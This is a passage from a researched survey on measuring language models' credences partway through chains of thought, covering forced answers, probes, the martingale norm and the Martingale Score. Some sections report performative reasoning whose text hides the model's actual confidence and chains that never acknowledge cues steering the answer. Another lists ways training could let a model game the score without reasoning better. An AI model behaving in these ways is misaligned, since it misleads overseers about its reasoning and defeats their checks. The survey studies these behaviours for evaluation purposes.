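| Accuracy | A chosen list of predictors | On average over a chosen distribution | #P-hard for linear merges in the example of normal variables |

No real reasoner can meet the first requirement by copying the published algorithm, which must run a growing number of traders every day and then find prices that none of them can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal. A person or a program can apply the same idea on a small scale by testing a few simple predictors against their own record. For example, the student could check whether her credences tend to fall when they start high, or to rise when she likes the answer. If she finds such a pattern, she can correct for it next time.

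The hardness result of Christiano and colleagues suggests a possible source of such biases. A reasoner who finds five arguments for a conclusion may be unable to work out how much they overlap, and so may count the same consideration several times. She cannot always avoid this by thinking harder about the question. But if she often double-counts, her credences will be too extreme on average, and her record should show it. Credences lie between 0 and 1, so a thousand independent questions with known answers are enough to measure her average error to within about three percentage points. She can find and correct this bias without calculating how much any two of her arguments overlap.

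## What counts as a model's credence partway through a chain of thought

A reasoner can look for bias in her past changes of credence only if she knows what her credences were. A person interrupted while reasoning can usually say how confident she is. Researchers use at least four measures of a language model's credence partway through a chain of thought, and these can give different numbers at the same point in the same text.

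### Four readings

The most direct measure of a model's credence is the confidence stated in its text. Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained to predict real-world events, ends each forecast with a probability. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compare this probability with other measures. If the text contains no number, a second model can judge it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave partial chains of thought to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked which of four options, if any, the text had settled on.

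To get a forced answer, researchers cut the chain off, close the part of the text reserved for reasoning, and add a prompt for the answer. The model then computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, keep only the scores z₁, …, zₘ of the m answer options and turn them into probabilities:

q(option j) = exp(zⱼ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)].

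Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for options A to D would give A a probability of 0.61, B 0.22, and C and D 0.08 each. Computing these probabilities takes one pass through the network and generates no new text. For open-ended questions, researchers let the model write a short answer instead.

The continuation probability takes much more computation to estimate. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by stopping at every sixteenth token, letting the model finish its reasoning 16 times from that point, and counting how often each answer results. Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate, so some of the movement between estimates is sampling noise. Even if the true value stays at 0.5, two successive estimates will differ by about 0.14 on average.

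A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. What the probe measures depends on what its designers train it to predict. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs to predict the model's final answer, so in effect it estimates the continuation probability with little compute. Sarfati and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

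### Why the continuation probability cannot drift

Let q(h) be the probability that the model will end with answer X, given the text h so far. Let m(w | h) be the probability that it generates token w next. The possible next tokens form a partition, so by the law of total probability

q(h) = Σ m(w | h) × q(h + w),

where h + w is the text with w added. The right-hand side is the expected continuation probability one token later, so it equals the present one. Repeating the step extends the result to any later point, including the end of the chain. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give this argument for the probability that the final answer is correct, and it works equally well for any particular answer.

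Suppose the first step of a chain leads with probability 0.6 to a point from which 90 per cent of continuations end in X, and with probability 0.4 to a point from which 20 per cent do. The starting value is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62,

which is also the expected value after the step.

The proof requires the model to draw its tokens from the same distribution that defines the continuation probability. Suppose an experimenter estimates the starting value at the usual temperature and gets 0.62, but then generates the chain at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. If the two possible first steps become equally likely and the value after each stays the same, the average after the first step is 0.55. The apparent drift of −0.07 comes entirely from the change in temperature.

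The probabilities being compared must also be for the same event. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines a model that answers the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, and tracks the probabilities it gives for its next answer. These can drift because the "next answer" is a different event each time. For example, a model might choose X with probability 0.6 the first time and 0.8 every time after that, regardless of its earlier answers.

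### Passing on one reading and failing on another

The forced answer has no such guarantee. In the example, suppose the model would give X a probability of 0.5 if it had to answer at the start. Once the reasoning is complete, the forced answer is just the model's ordinary answer, and 62 per cent of chains end in X. The forced answer therefore rises by 0.12 on average, though the continuation probability doesn't drift at all. In general,

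(forced answer now) + (expected drift still to come) = (continuation probability now).

Zhou and colleagues derive this identity and illustrate it with two chains that have the same continuation probability, a 50 per cent chance of ending correctly. If stopped now, the first would answer correctly 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, so further reasoning is likely to harm the first answer and improve the second.

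In one of their experiments, the two readings differed sharply. The experimenters selected 90 points at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, had reached the correct answer to a competition mathematics problem. At each point, they inserted a sentence announcing an error and giving a wrong answer as the right one. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct 32 per cent of the time, and 64 per cent repeated the planted answer. When the model continued reasoning, its final answer was correct 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as without the inserted sentence.

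If a model's credence is its forced answer, the identity implies that the credence has no drift exactly when the forced answer equals the continuation probability. Requiring this is stricter than the martingale norm, because the continuation probability is the average that the model's reasoning actually leads to, whether or not the model can predict it.

A researcher who knows the correct answer can predict drift in a model's credence that is not the model's fault. To apply the norm fairly, she has to choose which answer's credence to track without looking at the solution. For example, she could track whichever answer has the highest credence at the start.

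A researcher also has to follow the same chains throughout. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy among the small model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the chains still running at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points. The average fell because chains with correct answers tended to finish early and leave the group, which lowered it by 16.8 points.

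### Which reading deserves the name

The continuation probability has the weakest claim to be a credence, because it measures how likely the model is to give an answer. Someone about to take LSQ, the drug that convinces people they can fly, doesn't believe now that she can fly. But she will almost certainly say so tomorrow, so her continuation probability for that answer is close to 1. If continuation probabilities counted as credences, nobody could violate the martingale norm, however badly they expected to reason.

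A model may also have a continuation probability of 1 for an answer it is not certain is true. If its credence that a coin will land heads is 70 per cent and it has to guess, it may answer "heads" every time.

Sarfati and colleagues' tests of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Eternis-Forecaster provide evidence of the same gap. They asked it 296 questions ten times each at ten temperatures. The share of runs that gave the most common answer to a question is in effect the continuation probability of the leading answer before any reasoning. As they raised the temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6, this share fell from 66 to 30 per cent, but the model's accuracy stayed near 37 per cent and its stated confidence near 50 per cent.

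Stated confidence at least concerns the right proposition, but it may be a poor report of the model's credence. When the same model gave its forecasts a probability of about 0.93, they were right 70 per cent of the time. Overconfidence alone does not show that a stated number isn't the model's credence, since people can be overconfident too. There would be more reason to doubt the number if the model acted as though its credence were different.

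A probe trained on correctness was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.044 compared with 0.093. But it was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Given one of each, both methods gave the right forecast the higher number about 76 per cent of the time. The probe's advantage in this model therefore seems to be a correction learned from known outcomes, much like Briggs's D_r, and not an opinion the model already had. In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was also better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, giving the right one the higher number 78 per cent of the time, compared with 69 for stated confidence. That model's activations therefore contained information missing from its stated confidence, but whether this information counts as the model's opinion depends on whether the model uses it.

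The forced answer is the best candidate for the model's credence, because it shows what the model would do if it had to act now, which is what credence means in the betting arguments. The coin example is a problem here too, since a model forced to choose may always choose heads. A better test would force the model to accept or refuse bets at various odds. If it would pay 60 cents but not 80 for a ticket worth $1 if X is true, its credence in X is between 0.6 and 0.8.

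A model may also handle the interruption badly because its training did not prepare it for one. Boppana and colleagues suggest this may be why forced answers lag behind probes in smaller models. The planted sentence raises a similar doubt, since the model may have been copying the last answer it saw. A forced answer counts as a credence only if it stays stable when the prompt is reworded and agrees with the model's other choices.

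### When answers settle

In several studies, a model forced to answer before reasoning often gave the same answer it eventually reached after reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Eternis-Forecaster on 302 questions. In ten runs it reasoned freely, and in ten others an empty reasoning section made it answer at once. The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67 per cent of these questions, and on 64 and 56 per cent of questions in two other sets. Reasoning left stated confidence almost unchanged and raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set.

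That 67 per cent should be compared with how often separate reasoned runs agree with one another. In the smaller model, no more than about two thirds of reasoned runs gave the most common answer, even at low temperatures. If the larger model varies as much, forced answers may match the most common answer about as often as a single reasoned run would.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, another small reasoning model, the answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries on average, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. But the rate varied widely between tasks. Excluding brief flips, the answer changed in 1 per cent of tasks that required choosing a software tool, 33 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 77 per cent of mathematics problems with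 numerical answers, so "decide early" describes the model's work on mathematics poorly.

How often a model changes its initial answer during a chain of thought also depends on its training. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions for which other research had mostly found little benefit from a chain of thought. Models trained to follow instructions changed their initial answer in 25 per cent of cases, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning in 24 per cent, and models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning in 65 per cent. In this last group, the probability a model gave its final answer often jumped at the last step, which suggests that these models needed the whole chain.

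Boppana and colleagues tested the same models on an easy benchmark, MMLU-Redux, which is mostly recall of general knowledge, and a hard one, GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the easy test, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the chain, long before the judge could find it in the text. On the hard test, all three began near chance and improved together.

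They measured the difference by dividing each chain into twentieths and comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the judge's accuracy rose. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on the easy test and 0.012 on the hard one. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of the gap remained on the hard test.

They call reasoning "performative" if the model is already confident but the text does not reveal it. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option over 90 per cent from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Part of the measured gap arises because the judge was instructed to name no answer until the text indicated one. A student who knows the answer but writes out her working before stating it would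 produce the same gap without pretending to be unsure.

Deliberation may still matter a good deal after a model reaches its final answer. Datta and colleagues record only which answer leads, so they count a rise in credence from 0.51 to 0.99 as no change. The tokens after the last change of answer also include checks that might have found a mistake and overturned the answer, even if they didn't. We can identify the last change only in hindsight, so the moment it happens is not a stopping time.

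Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues avoid the first problem by following the whole distribution of answers. They tested 16 models on four sets of mathematics and science questions, and located the point after which one answer keeps a continuation probability of at least 0.8. This point varied more between chains from the same model on the same task than between models or between tasks. Model-task pairs with high accuracy tended to settle earlier than average, but a model can also settle early on a wrong answer.

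### If the text does not carry the change of mind

Suppose a model's forced answer gives X a probability of 0.95 both before it writes anything and at the end. In its text, though, the model first calls the question wide open and then gradually argues for X. A judge who reads only the text might record a rise from 0.5 to 0.95. If this happened on many questions, the judge would find a large, predictable drift, but the drift would be in the model's account of its thinking and not in its credences as measured by forced answers.

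A model's credence may also change without any sign in the text. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the material they gave the smaller forecaster. This moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of them the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs. The correctness probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5 per cent of those 107 cases. This is not pure deliberation, because the evidence changed, but it shows that the text can omit something that affects the answer. However, the comparison of the reasoning relied on the overlap of words and characters, so it could have missed a short but important change of wording.

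A chain of thought can also influence the answer without explaining it honestly. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. In some of the imitation-trained models, chains that never acknowledged the cue still raised the probability of the suggested answer step by step. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, that probability could be high and steady from the start even when the text did acknowledge the cue, so an honest explanation may have no effect on the answer.

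A test of the martingale norm therefore cannot use the text alone to show whether the model's credence drifted. A researcher needs to measure the credence at both ends of the interval, for example by forcing the model to answer at each point. If the forced answer at the start of the chain is already the final one, any deliberation took place while the network was processing the question. The chain then passes the test trivially, and the result gives no information about how the model arrived at its answer.

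### Do unfinished thoughts answer to the same norms?

So far we have assumed that a credence held mid-reasoning is the same kind of state as one held at the end. Julia Staffel, in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that the two play different roles and answer to different norms. A terminal attitude is a conclusion the thinker adopts once she thinks she has examined her evidence sufficiently, and a transitional attitude is a placeholder she uses while still reasoning. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel holds that credences can play either role, but beliefs are suitable only as conclusions.

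In Staffel's main example, Manny has committed a murder and framed Fred. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and becomes 90 per cent confident that Fred did it. As she examines the same evidence more closely, she notices inconsistencies and her confidence drops to 2 per cent. Her early credence differs from her conclusion in three ways. It is less stable, she would not assert it without qualification or arrest Fred because of it, and she does not yet adjust her other opinions to fit it.

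Staffel thinks the 90 per cent can be rational even though Fletcher's total evidence never supported it. A transitional attitude is rational if the thinker uses a permissible method, the attitude suits the evidence she has considered and how she has considered it, and she bases the attitude on that evidence and reasoning. These conditions still rule out some attitudes. Suppose Fletcher noticed only that the evidence pointed to Fred, and adopted a credence of 2 per cent by following a rule of believing the opposite of what the evidence suggests. Her credence would match the one she should end up with, but at that stage it would be less rational than 90 per cent.

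These conditions do not mention what Fletcher expects to think later, so they do not obviously include the martingale norm. If discovering a frame-up on a closer look would lower her credence to 2 per cent, and finding none would leave it at no more than 100 per cent, the norm allows her a credence of 90 per cent now only if she thinks the chance of that discovery is about 10 per cent or less. If she knows that closer looks often overturn her first impressions, 90 per cent is too high. Staffel could also say that 90 per cent is too high a credence to base on a superficial look, but the definition does not specify how much allowance the thinker must make for this.

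The main alternative keeps a single standard for both kinds of attitude. It can count both of Fletcher's credences as rational because she understands her evidence better at the end. Staffel objects that if two credences are rational by the same standard, Fletcher should be equally able to assert and act on either, but only the later one is a proper basis for saying who did it. A reviewer of the paper proposed that second-order credences could explain the difference. Early on, Fletcher has little confidence that 90 per cent is the right response to her evidence, so she is reluctant to rely on it.

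Good's theorem supports the single standard too. Thinking longer is usually worth more to Fletcher than arresting Fred now, so she should wait even if her 90 per cent credence is an ordinary one. If she had to act at once, she would have nothing better to act on. Staffel agrees that people sometimes have to act on transitional attitudes, for instance when time runs out on a test. That makes it hard to exempt such attitudes from the norms for credences that guide action.

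The distinction partly answers the Dutch book arguments. A thinker who refuses to bet until she has finished reasoning cannot suffer a sure loss from the difference between her early and late prices. But a model that is forced to answer early cannot refuse, and has to treat a placeholder as a conclusion. So on Staffel's view, a difference between the forced answer and the final one need not show that the model's reasoning was at fault. If the model has to act before it finishes reasoning, however, the placeholder determines what it does, and a predictable error in the placeholder can do harm even if the final answer would have been right.

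## Testing chains of thought for predictable belief change

The Martingale Score, which He and colleagues devised, checks a language model's record of credence changes for bias.

### The Martingale Score

For each step of a chain of thought, He and colleagues take the credence before the step, b, and the change that follows, Δb. They then fit a straight line through the points:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error.

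The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It is zero if the starting credence does not help predict the change. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, the average change from a starting credence of 0.8 is 0.06 higher than the average change from 0.2.

The tests covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Each model answered three kinds of question. Forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. In paper review, the model decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a submission. Each model worked with no system prompt, with a prompt to be critical of its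 prior opinion, and with a prompt to argue only for that opinion. It either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. Combining the six models, three kinds of question and three prompt conditions gives 54 setups for chain of thought and another 54 for debate.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, and significantly so in 48. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on value-laden questions. Each slope is for a single step, and the drift compounds over several steps. If credences above 0.5 drift up and those below it drift down, a credence that starts at 0.7 reaches 0.75 after six steps at the forecasting slope, and 0.86 at the slope for value-laden questions.

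The average for paper review ignores the signs of the slopes. With signs included, the published slopes average 0.057. All three negative slopes come from paper review under the prompt to argue for one side, where one would expect the most entrenchment. These slopes may be negative because one-sided argument pushes every credence towards the same end. If credences of 0.4 and 0.6 both rise to 0.9, the lower one rises more, and the slope is −1.

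The critical prompt made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with it, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the one-sided prompt, with overlapping margins of error. He and colleagues conclude from a regression over all the setups that debate reduces entrenchment. Under debate, none of the 18 slopes in forecasting differed significantly from zero, but all 18 in paper review were positive, averaging 0.143.

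Chain of thought in forecasting comes closest to pure deliberation. In paper review, the model also reads the reviewers' comments and the replies to them, which may change its credence. In debate, it responds to arguments from another copy of itself.

It is also unclear whose credence the score measures. A judge, usually GPT-4o, reads the chain and gives a probability after each step. It is instructed to report its own belief as an "independent third-party observer", starting before it reads any of the reasoning. Unlike a forced answer, the judge's probability shows how the text affects an observer. Suppose the judge and the model both lean towards yes, and the judge moves from 0.7 to 0.8 after reading mostly arguments for yes. The judge is at fault if it could have expected those arguments, but the model's own credence may not have moved at all.

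Ratings from three other models and two people correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, though each person rated only about 20 problems. This agreement suggests that different readers respond to the text similarly, but it does not show that their ratings match the model's credence.

### A fault in the thinking or in the starting credence

Even with perfect readings, a positive slope can come from good or bad reasoning. In both cases below, half the questions start at 0.7 and half at 0.3.

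| | Cautious start | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Share true among claims starting at 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share true among claims starting at 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| What thinking does | Always finds the truth | Moves 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.1 |
| Slope | +1 | +1 |
| Brier score before thinking | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Brier score after thinking | 0 | 0.25 |

With the cautious start, claims at 0.7 rise by 0.2 on average and claims at 0.3 fall by 0.2. The thinking is perfect, but the starting credences were too close to 0.5. In the entrenchment case, the starting credences were calibrated and the thinking made them miscalibrated. The Martingale Score is the same in both cases, so we need the correct answers to tell them apart.

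He and colleagues do have correct answers for the forecasting questions. Setups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25. On the fitted line for chain of thought, the score is slightly better than that at a slope of zero and slightly worse at a slope of 0.04.

This link is a correlation across setups, although they describe it as causal. They controlled for the model, prompt, domain and reasoning technique, but no experiment changed only the slope. General overconfidence, for instance, could worsen both numbers. They also say they did not establish the link for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

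The Brier scores still help locate the fault. A calibrated forecaster with credence b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is at most 0.25. Apart from sampling error, a setup that scores above 0.25 must therefore have ended with miscalibrated credences, so an overly cautious start cannot fully explain the fault.

He and colleagues also report that reasoning brought credences slightly closer to the truth on average. This is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it sounds, because they measured absolute distance, which can shrink when credences are exaggerated. In the entrenchment case, the average distance from the truth falls from 0.42 to 0.34 even though the Brier score gets worse.

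A model's credence changes can still be predictable when the slope is zero. If thinking raises every credence by 0.1, the line is flat and the drift appears only in the intercept β₀, which the score leaves out. Opposite drifts can also cancel. Suppose equal numbers of claims start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and thinking raises the credences at 0.2 and 0.8 by 0.1 and lowers those at 0.5 by 0.2. The slope and the average change are both zero, yet anyone who knows the starting credence can predict the change. Drifts can also cancel across topics, if a model entrenches on politics and overcorrects on science. The score depends on the choice of questions, as accuracy does, so researchers should also report the average change for each topic and each range of starting credences.

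### Noise in the readings

Random error in measuring a credence lowers the estimated slope. Suppose a model's true credence is 0.6 but the first reading is 0.7. The error is unlikely to recur, so the next reading will probably be lower. High readings therefore tend to be followed by lower ones, and low readings by higher ones, even if the model's credences never change.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, calculate the size of this bias. If the true credences have variance V and the errors have variance σ², an agent who satisfies the martingale norm will, over many questions, have a measured slope of

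−σ² / (V + σ²).

With standard deviations of 0.2 for the credences and 0.1 for the errors, this is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. With the same noise, a true slope of +0.1 would appear as −0.12, so a model that entrenches would seem to overreact.

Noise of this kind cannot explain the positive slopes in He and colleagues' study, though it may have hidden part of the drift. It could explain some of the negative slopes.

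To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues bring in the reading before the starting one. Where bₜ is the reading at step t, their corrected slope is

Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁).

The earlier reading bₜ₋₁ reflects the agent's true credence but contains none of the errors in bₜ or bₜ₊₁, so those errors drop out of both covariances. In 300 simulated runs with a perfect Bayesian and noisy readings, the uncorrected slope was −0.035, and the corrected slope was 0.002, not significantly different from zero. Akke and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.8 found the bias during a search for bugs, but its proposed fix did not fully work.

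The correction needs at least three readings per chain, with independent errors. The judge used by He and colleagues gives its credences for a whole chain in a single reply, so if it misreads one step, it may misread the next in the same way. A researcher applying the correction would do better to ask for each reading separately.

### Movement and uncertainty

The economists' comparison of movement with the reduction in uncertainty is another test of the same norm. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the movement in a step from b to b′ as (b′ − b)². The reduction in uncertainty is b(1 − b) − b′(1 − b′). When one is subtracted from the other, the terms in b′² cancel, which leaves

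movement − reduction = (2b − 1)(b − b′).

Under the martingale norm, the expected value of b′ is b, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This holds for each step, and so for a whole chain.

In one of their examples, an observer watches two tosses of a fair coin and starts with credence 1/4 that both will land heads. If the first toss is tails, her credence drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to 1 or 0 after the second toss, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her expected movement is 3/16. That equals her initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4, which the two tosses remove entirely. The arithmetic is the same for someone checking a proof with two independent steps, each with an even chance of being sound.

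Movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty when credences tend to move back towards 0.5, and falls short of it when they tend to move away from 0.5. The test is therefore closely related to the Martingale Score. If the starting credences average 0.5, the average excess movement is −2 × β₁ × V, where V is the variance of the starting credences. For the cautious start in the table, this gives −2 × 1 × 0.04 = −0.08, which matches the difference between the movement of 0.13 and the reduction in uncertainty of 0.21. Excess movement therefore cannot distinguish the cautious start from entrenchment either.

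It also misses any drift that starts at exactly 0.5, where the factor 2b − 1 is zero. A model that always moves from 0.5 to 0.75 passes. So does the overreactor, who goes from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 when her thinking justifies only 0.6 or 0.4. Adding the correct answer to the record as a last step reveals the overreaction. The movement from 0.9 or 0.1 to the truth, which is her Brier score, averages 0.33, but she had only 0.09 of uncertainty left.

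Movement, unlike the slope, can be evidence that a single chain of thought departs from Bayesian updating. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5 per cent chance of a total movement above 2.69. Suppose a model's credence climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 and then crosses between 0.9 and 0.1 four times. Its movement is 0.16 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.72, just over that threshold. There is no similar threshold for too little movement, because a Bayesian can approach certainty in very small steps.

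Such swings may reflect more than writing style. Boppana and colleagues found that when a model backtracks or reports a sudden realisation, its internal state usually shifts too. But measurement noise with standard deviation σ adds 2σ² to the measured movement at every step. If σ is 0.1, a hundred steps add about 2.0 to the total even when the true credence never changes. A researcher therefore has to measure the noise before concluding that a model's credence wavers over a long chain.

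People tend to change their credences too much. When over 3,000 forecasters updated their views on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, their credences showed about 20 per cent more movement than reduction in uncertainty. However, they were responding to news, so this excess movement does not show how they would change their minds by thinking alone.

### Overreaction to new data

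Akke and colleagues applied the noise-corrected versions of both tests to newer models that also receive new evidence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the best option in a large set, such as the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction. In each cycle, the model proposed a batch of experiments and saw the results, which came from published datasets. A judge read the model's reasoning and estimated the model's credence that each ingredient belonged to the best combination.

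The models overreacted on every dataset in this part of the study. Their slopes were negative, and their credences moved more than their gain in certainty justified. Credences moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. The pattern remained when the experimenters replaced the chemicals' names with labels, and when they presented the task as a search over unrelated words, such as makes of car and kinds of tree. Credences inferred from the models' choices of experiment had a correlation of 0.76 with the judge's, so the overreaction was not just emphatic language.

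This looks like the opposite of He and colleagues' result, but here each cycle brings new measurements, so the changes are not pure deliberation. A model can give too much weight both to a new result and to its own arguments for what it already thinks. For example, a result that justifies moving from 0.5 to 0.6 might take it to 0.8, and further thought might then take it to 0.85. With only one reading per cycle, a researcher cannot tell how much of the total change came from the thinking.

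The strength of the evidence may also matter. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* reports experiments in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. A few noisy measurements from a space of thousands of combinations are weak evidence. Akke and colleagues cite earlier work in which models, like people, overreacted to weak evidence in card-drawing tasks.

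### Imagined data and repeated answers

A model can also respond to data it has made up. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagine a drug trial with 100 patients, half of whose results are in. A model could predict the result for patient 51 immediately, or it could first generate results for patients 51 to 99 and then predict patient 100. If the order of the patients is irrelevant, the two predictions should agree on average, because the invented results add no information. If they don't, the model's own invented data has changed its prediction, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

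Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 on sequences of simple random outcomes. After observing 50 yes-or-no results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian while generating 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more common when the models generated 100 results. Falck and colleagues point out that small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour with each result, it has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 results and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Lapses accumulate in the same way over a long chain of thought.

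*From Drift to Coherence* applies the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The experimenters asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to write a long list of answers to the same question, drawing each answer independently from the model's own probabilities. The first and tenth answers should therefore have the same distribution, but the average distribution shifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Most of this early drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given separately.

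A preliminary experiment extends this to reasoning. OLMo 3.1 32B wrote a series of worked solutions to each problem in a set of mathematics and science problems. The experimenters converted the solutions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and tracked their average. The average also shifted early and then steadied. But a steady average shows only that the solutions had become similar in content. The model could still have been drifting from one answer to another, because solutions that differ in one digit have nearly the same embedding.

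### Training the drift away

The same study also trained the models to reduce this drift, by adjusting each model's early answer probabilities to match its own later ones, which were held fixed. Drift fell sharply in both models. Llama's accuracy hardly changed. With five earlier answers in the prompt, it went from 61.2 to 62.2 per cent on one benchmark, from 80.7 to 80.5 on another and from 78.0 to 77.0 on a third. Asking the question once, without the earlier answers or the training, gave 61.2, 80.5 and 78.0 per cent.

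The effect on calibration was mixed. The published results allow twelve comparisons between the trained and untrained versions of the two models, and the trained version was better calibrated in eight. It did better in all four comparisons on CommonsenseQA, the source of the training questions, but in only four of the eight on the other two benchmarks. *From Drift to Coherence* warns that the method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

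The two cases in the earlier table show why. This kind of training moves the starting credence to the average credence after thinking. In the cautious case, it would move starting credences of 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.1, improving their Brier score from 0.13 to 0.09. In the entrenchment case, it would make the same changes but worsen the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25. The slope would fall to zero in both cases, but in the entrenchment case the model would be biased from the outset. Training the final credences to match the starting ones would fix the entrenchment, but it would teach the cautious model to ignore sound reasoning.

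He and colleagues propose turning the Martingale Score into a training objective and checking whether the Brier score improves along with it. They leave the experiment to later work. A model could lower its score in several ways without reasoning any better:

- It could refuse to change its mind, so that every Δb is zero.
- It could state its conclusion in the first line, so that the judge's credence is already high when the later steps begin.
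- It could hedge its early statements at random. If starting credences have a standard deviation of 0.2, an error of only 0.063 in the readings is enough to hide a slope of +0.1.
- It could write more evenly balanced text while its forced answers drifted as before.

Training may not produce any of these tricks, but if it did, the score would not reveal them. A researcher should check the result with a way of reading the model's credence that the training did not use. If the training relied on a judge, for instance, she can compare forced answers before and after the chain, and score both against outcomes the model could not have known.

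Where correct answers exist, training directly for a good Brier score at both ends of the chain is safer. If a model is calibrated at both ends on every group of claims with the same starting credence, its credences cannot drift predictably from that starting point. The Martingale Score would then be low without being a training target, and it could still serve as an independent check. Value-laden questions, which had the steepest average slope under chain of thought, have no agreed answers to train on. For these questions, a drop in the Martingale Score is hard to interpret unless several different measures of the model's credence agree.

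### Newer tests of reasoning models

The study by He and colleagues included one model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, DeepSeek R1. It drifted less than the other models, but they did not study such models systematically. Most of the newer experiments on reasoning models measure when the answer settles rather than whether the direction of change was predictable. Their results still affect how to use the score.

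Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. They found that a model typically passes through temporary guesses and then jumps, often in a single step, to a stable, high-confidence answer. Later steps leave the probability unchanged. Stopping at the jump shortened chains by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of performance.

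If most steps leave the credence unchanged, a slope calculated per step can badly understate the drift. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and the credence moves from 0.7 to 0.9, or from 0.3 to 0.1, entirely in the fifth. The slope is +1 when calculated from start to finish, but only 0.04 when calculated over all ten steps. A model could therefore improve its score by padding its chains with steps that change nothing. Measuring from the start to the jump would avoid this problem, but the jump is not a stopping time if it can be recognised only in hindsight. Scalena and colleagues could also detect the stage of reasoning from the model's activations as it worked, which gives a legitimate place to stop.

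Other experiments found no early decision. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the experimenters cut chains off after each step and asked the model for an immediate answer. Among trials that ended correctly, fewer than 5 per cent had the correct answer after the first step, and accuracy then rose gradually. On such tasks the model changes its answer as it writes the chain, so researchers can measure the change.

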